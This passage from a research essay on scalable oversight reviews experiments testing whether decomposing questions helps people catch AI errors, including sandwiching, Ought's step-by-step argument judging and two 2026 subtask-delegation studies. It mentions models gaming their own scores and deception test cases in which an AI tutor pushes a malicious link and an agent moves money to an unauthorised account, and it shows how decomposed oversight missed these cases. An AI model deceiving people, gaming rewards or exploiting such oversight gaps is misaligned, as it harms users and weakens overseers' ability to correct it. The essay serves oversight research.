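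Better performance gives developers a reason to score nodes individually. When Gandhi and colleagues gave every node the root's score instead of its own, success on the crafting tasks fell from 89% to 79%. Their formula works with any measure of a node's success, so the score could come from a person's judgement.

The obstacle is the amount of human work required. On the second game, Recursive Agent Optimization called a language-model judge 147,800 times during training. At the 1.8 minutes that raters needed to compare two short summaries, people would need about 4,400 hours to make that many judgements. SERA used the judge only to train its rubrics, so it needed 35,800 calls, or about 1,100 hours of human work. A person could also read a rubric before the copy starts work, which takes less time than reading everything the copy did. But people labelling the attempts would still have to know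 which had succeeded. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model might learn to game its own scores where outside checks are sparse or unreliable, and they leave to future work the tasks whose final outcome nobody can verify exactly.

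## Testing whether decomposition improves human judgement

Paying people to judge the nodes of a tree makes sense only if they judge better when someone splits the question for them. Most experiments on decomposition can't show whether they do. Players in the programming relay continued from each other's notes instead of answering subquestions. The study of faithful reasoning by Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only models, and debate trials measure whether a judge picks the right side. One experiment from 2020 and two from 2026 came closer by giving people pieces of a question and comparing the outcome with a trusted answer.

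### What a fair test needs

Suppose a trustee of the charity has 15 minutes to say whether the 200-page report shows that the treasurer knew. This question suits a test because the trustee can't settle it alone in that time. The tester also needs a trusted answer, perhaps from someone who has read the whole report, and has to keep it from the trustee until the end. The tester should then compare the trustee's accuracy when using the tree with the accuracy of the trustee alone and of the model alone. If the model is right 80% of the time and the trustee using the tree is right only 75% of the time, the charity would do better to accept the model's answers.

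Even a large improvement over the person alone may mean little. Imagine 100 such questions, of which the trustee gets 60 right alone and the model gets 80. A trustee who copies every answer from the model improves by 20 points and catches none of its 20 mistakes. Catching them is the reason for having an overseer, so the tester also has to report how often people are right when the model is wrong. Write $q_1$ for a person's accuracy on the questions the model gets right and $q_0$ for their accuracy on those it gets wrong. Then

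$$P(\text{person right}) = P(\text{model right})\,q_1 + P(\text{model wrong})\,q_0.$$

Copying raises $q_1$ to 1 and lowers $q_0$ to 0. If the model is usually right, overall accuracy can rise while $q_0$ collapses.

Much of this design goes back to Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra proposed that researchers practise on models that already know more about some subject than the people overseeing them. Her example was health advice from GPT-3, which was trained on far more medical text than most people ever read but by default wrote like a random internet user. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues turned the proposal into a detailed experimental design, which they call sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The ordinary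 participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only assess the result at the end. The participants are then in the position everyone would be in with a model that no expert can match, except that the experts can tell them afterwards whether they succeeded.

A commenter on Cotra's post pointed out that people have faced this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one, but an owner who is also a lawyer usually gets a better contract than the two working together.

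Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which people chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other had five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Stories in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
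| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The researchers didn't report accuracy on the model's errors, but people who beat a model by ten points must be correcting at least ten of its mistakes per hundred questions. This is approximate because the model answered a larger set of questions than the people did. So the help was real, but the sample was tiny. Each figure for people comes from four participants, after the researchers excluded the best of five in each group for doing too well without help. The researchers also revealed the right answer after every question, which an overseer of a stronger model would never get. Even when the group's combined vote was most confident, it was wrong 19% of the time on the exam questions and 12% of the time on the stories.

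Some participants split the questions without being told to. Some asked the model whether each of the four options was true or false, resetting the conversation between questions so that one answer couldn't influence the next. Others asked for facts and definitions before asking for the answer. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". These habits resemble a tree whose copies work in separate contexts, with the person as the root. But the experiment had no group that chatted without splitting, so it can't show how much these habits contributed.

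### Film reviews in small steps

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested the local check with people in every role. An "expert" read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or false, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it.

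Each judge saw one step of the argument, without seeing the review, and estimated how likely the step was to hold. Some judged whether quotations supported a subclaim, and others whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed. Altogether the researchers collected 2,722 judgements.

The experiment compared three depths of decomposition. At depth 0, people saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, subclaims connected the quotations to the claim, and an argument had about four steps.

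| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought concluded that judges who each see one step can tell some good arguments from bad ones, but that the method was brittle. The researchers chose the pass mark for each depth after seeing the data, to keep accepted falsehoods rare. At depth 2, their rule judged each step by nearly the most sceptical judge's estimate. When they instead required the median estimate to exceed 75%, accuracy fell from 69% to 55%. They also wrote that the results don't show a difference between one level and two; the two rows in the table differ by about one claim in each column.

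This caution also caused 14 of the 24 true claims to fail. With about four steps per argument, judges with an 81% chance of passing each good step would produce roughly this result. If the errors were independent, judges would need a 99.2% chance per step to do equally well on an argument with 111 steps. They would therefore have to become much more reliable before anyone could apply the same rule to a tree the size of the inquiry's.

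The mistakes are more informative than the scores. In one argument, the claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. Both sound right, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to establish the claim. The second expert couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and the review has no sentence about what the argument was missing. In eight of the nine false arguments that the researchers examined for this kind of failure, judges had overlooked missing evidence.

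Another claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations, which called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats", looked convincing on their own, but another part of the review shows that one of them has finished college. The context needed to rebut the quotations was spread over the whole review and didn't fit into 200 characters. The forgery on page 190 of the inquiry report poses the same difficulty, except that here the second expert had every reason to look for the contrary evidence.

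To test whether splitting helps, Ought needed a comparison group that spent a few minutes reading the review, which is about a page long, but it had no such group. The people at depth 0 had no evidence, so they were bound to do badly. The researchers list several other flaws. Ought's own employees wrote both the claims and the arguments, some judges saw more than one step of the same argument, and judges of the top step at depth 2 had somewhat more text than judges at depth 1. The researchers hoped to show later that an argument with five levels beats one with two.

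### Giving people the uncertain parts

In 2020 people had to write the decomposition trees, but by 2026 a model could do it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used a model to break questions down and sent people only the parts the model was unsure about. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, web research, long stories and the detection of deceptive AI assistants. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, while the majority answer from a small panel of online raters was right on 49.9%.

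The researchers tried their method, subtask delegation, on 191 of the questions on which the model was least confident. It worked as follows:

1. GPT-5-mini split the question into subtasks, about nine on average, answered each and stated its confidence.
2. If its confidence in an answer was below 80%, it sent that subtask to a person. This happened with one subtask in five.
3. The person answered those subtasks and could also change any of the others.
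4. GPT-5-mini combined all the subanswers into a final answer.

This setup almost exactly reverses the roles of person and model in iterated amplification, so the experiment tests whether people can correct a model's question tree while working within it.

The final comparison used 122 questions, the rest having gone into calibrating the method. The accuracy figures below are for the majority answer.

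| Source | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Delegation | Subtasks sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
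| Three deception sets | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0% | 2.3% to 12.5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% | 20.0% |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the gains of 10, 25 and 18 percentage points in the first three rows, which amount to two, four and two questions respectively. The clearest case for decomposition is FACTS Search, where a question might require several facts about a politician and then the one name that fits them all. Each fact can be looked up separately, and the model was often right to be unsure about one of them, which people could then search for. The questions from Humanity's Last Exam that were answered correctly with delegation were about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles. Splitting these questions may also have given people something definite to look up.

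The gain on QuALITY has little to do with human judgement. The model sent people about one subtask in 200, and it scored the same with delegation as it did alone. In effect, people who had struggled with the stories handed the questions to a model that could read the stories. The researchers think the structure helped focus attention on the right passages. That may be true of the model's own reading, but it can't show that people judged better.

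On deception, the summary of results reports no gain from delegation, but the detailed figures show that it did much worse than people alone. People alone were right about nine of the 17 conversations, and delegation was right about none. Raters only had to say whether an assistant's behaviour was suspicious, so random guessing would have got about half right. Xu and colleagues found that the subtasks left out this question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link while talking about gardening. The model split the task into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none about the tutor. In another, an agent had moved money to an unauthorised account, and the 14 subtasks were about spreadsheet columns and checking payments. People could answer every subtask correctly without having any reason to mention the theft.

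Rating its own confidence didn't help the model notice. Across the deception sets, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On some of the science questions, it answered every subtask with at least 90% confidence, sent none to a person, and got the final answer wrong. A rule that sends people whatever the model doubts will keep the model's confident mistakes away from them, and those are the ones an overseer most needs to see. (The unaided score on the science questions may be slightly flattering. The right answer was always the first option, and people chose the first option more often than chance.)

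Over all 122 questions, delegation did worse than people alone, the model alone, and a much simpler kind of help that showed people the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. People given that simpler help scored 38.5%. On the 76 questions that the model got wrong, individual accuracy was about the same without help (19.3%) and with delegation (20.5%). The researchers suggest that delegation avoided over-reliance because people worked on subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But they describe an interface that displays the proposed answers, so it is hard to draw conclusions about over-reliance from this result.

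### More right answers and fewer corrections

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), several of the same researchers improved the method and tested it on a much larger scale. 416 raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. They judged, for example, whether an assistant had been deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two replies a user would prefer. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted.

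In the new version, called iterative subtask delegation, Gemini 3 Flash stated the aim of the whole task and explained how each subtask served it, to keep the original question in view. The researchers measured the model's confidence by having it answer each subtask several times and checking how often the answers agreed, rather than by asking it how sure it was. Confident answers appeared as suggestions that the rater could edit, and the rater filled in the rest. The model then either split what was still unresolved into further subtasks or drafted a final answer for the rater to review. As in amplification, the person made the final decision.

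Accuracy rose from 62.5% without help to 64.5% with it. On the items that Gemini got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Both can be true because the model was usually right. Gemini erred on about 36.6% of the items, so the share of all items on which people could correct it was

$$0.366 \times 0.362 \approx 13.2\%$$

without help, and

$$0.366 \times 0.218 \approx 8.0\%$$

with it. The rest follows by subtraction:

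| Share of all items | Without help | With subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, model right | 49.3% | 56.5% |
| Person right, model wrong | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Person right overall | 62.5% | 64.5% |

People gained about seven points by agreeing with the model where it was right, and lost about five by agreeing with it where it was wrong. In numbers of items, the errors they could correct fell from roughly 520 to 320. The two added points of accuracy are worth little to an overseer who already has the model's answers, and the lost corrections are worth a lot. If somebody could always tell whether to believe the person or the model, the two together would have been right on 76.6% of items before and 71.4% after. (Nobody can do that yet. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for choosing between the two, and on average even the best rule in each did slightly worse than whichever of the person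 and the model was more accurate.)

The effect also varied widely between tasks. On 120 questions about when the law or medicine should treat groups of people differently, accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points. These questions made up about 3% of the items but accounted for nearly half of the net gain. On a set of unsafe plans for a household robot, raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9%, so they let through about 50% more unsafe plans.

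One example shows how decomposing a question can steer a rater. A user worries that writing for streaming audiences has changed the art, and the rater chooses between two replies. All three unaided raters chose reply A, which matched the recorded preference. With help, raters saw questions such as which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, with "Option B" already filled in. One question, about whether both replies reused the same template, counted against B, but the final answer did not reflect it. All three raters chose B. They also took longer, which looked like deliberation even though the steps mostly restated the model's preference.

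In another example, the task was to find a Danish film director born 24 years after a singer and 60 years after a producer, neither of them named. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the three raters didn't see it. Each saw a set of subquestions that started from a different pre-filled producer or birth year, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Decomposition did harm here even though no rater deferred to Gemini's conclusion.

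These figures may not reflect the effect of decomposition. The researchers collected the conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so they call the comparisons observational. The people in each condition may have differed from the start. Differences in ability alone wouldn't explain the pattern, because a weaker group should do worse whether the model was right or wrong, but one group did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. Different habits might explain it, for instance if more people in one group consulted an AI elsewhere, but nobody recorded that.

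A more serious limit is that raters had few subtasks to do. In the largest dataset, on cultural knowledge, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks and left none open in 86.5% of sessions, so raters mostly reviewed a finished tree. Showing raters three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, with no splitting, had nearly the same effect, and accuracy on Sonnet's errors fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The two methods used different models, so the comparison is inexact, but the effect most likely came from seeing the model's answers rather than from the split itself.

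The model that assisted people also differed from the benchmark model. Only the benchmark model could search the web on the cultural questions and the web research, which together make up 39% of the items, so the assistant may have given a different answer on some items counted as model errors. The trusted answers also contain errors. The researchers required labels to be at least 90% accurate. If a tenth were wrong and the model was right in all those cases, more than a quarter of its apparent errors would be mistakes in the labels. The researchers found one case in which raters seemed to have trusted the model too much, but the transcript showed that the model was right and the label was wrong.

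### What would count against the scheme

The next test should assign people to conditions at random and give them all the same time. It should compare people using the tree with people alone, the model alone, and people who can talk to the same model without a tree. Without that last group, a gain may come from the model's knowledge, as it did on QuALITY. The tester should report accuracy on the model's errors for each kind of question. The report should also include how many subanswers people wrote or changed, how long they took, and how often they were wrong when they felt sure.

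What people see before they answer also matters. One group could answer the subquestions before seeing the model's answers, and another could see only evidence, like the memo and its date, without a verdict. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on a model more sensibly when they saw its search results but not its conclusion. Their own data suggest that it is worth shielding human judgement from the model's influence, because people's mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' did with each other.

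Such tests will need more questions as models improve, because only the model's errors are informative. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 36% to 46% on those errors, a tester needs roughly 375 of them in each condition, if the answers are independent. Getting 375 errors takes about 1,000 questions if the model errs on 37% of them, but 7,500 if it errs on 5%. Shi and colleagues considered more than forty sets of questions and kept eight, most often rejecting a set because a model could already answer nearly everything in it.

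Small details of data handling can also outweigh an effect of a few points. At first, the researchers' software rejected about a quarter of the unaided answers on cultural knowledge because people had typed them in an unexpected format. It rejected almost none of the aided answers, and this difference produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions. A tester should set the scoring rules and the pass mark in advance, and check that each condition loses about the same number of answers.

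Under these conditions, the most damaging result would be that people who answer the subquestions themselves still catch fewer of the model's errors than people with no help, because decomposition would then be weakening the oversight it is supposed to provide. If they catch more errors than people with no help, but no more than people who talk to the model for the same time, decomposition adds work without improving on conversation. It would also count against decomposition if a third or fourth level of subquestions never improved on the first, because the hope of overseeing work far beyond one person's reach depends on deeper levels being useful.

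It would be less damaging if decomposition helped only with chains of lookups. The method would then be limited to questions that somebody already knows how to split, but those still include a good deal of useful checking. Failures like the gardening conversation are harder to classify. A defender could say that the split was bad and that people never got a chance to judge. That defence is fair if a person is supposed to write the subquestions, but if a model is supposed to write them, the bad split is a failure of the scheme and the tester should count it.
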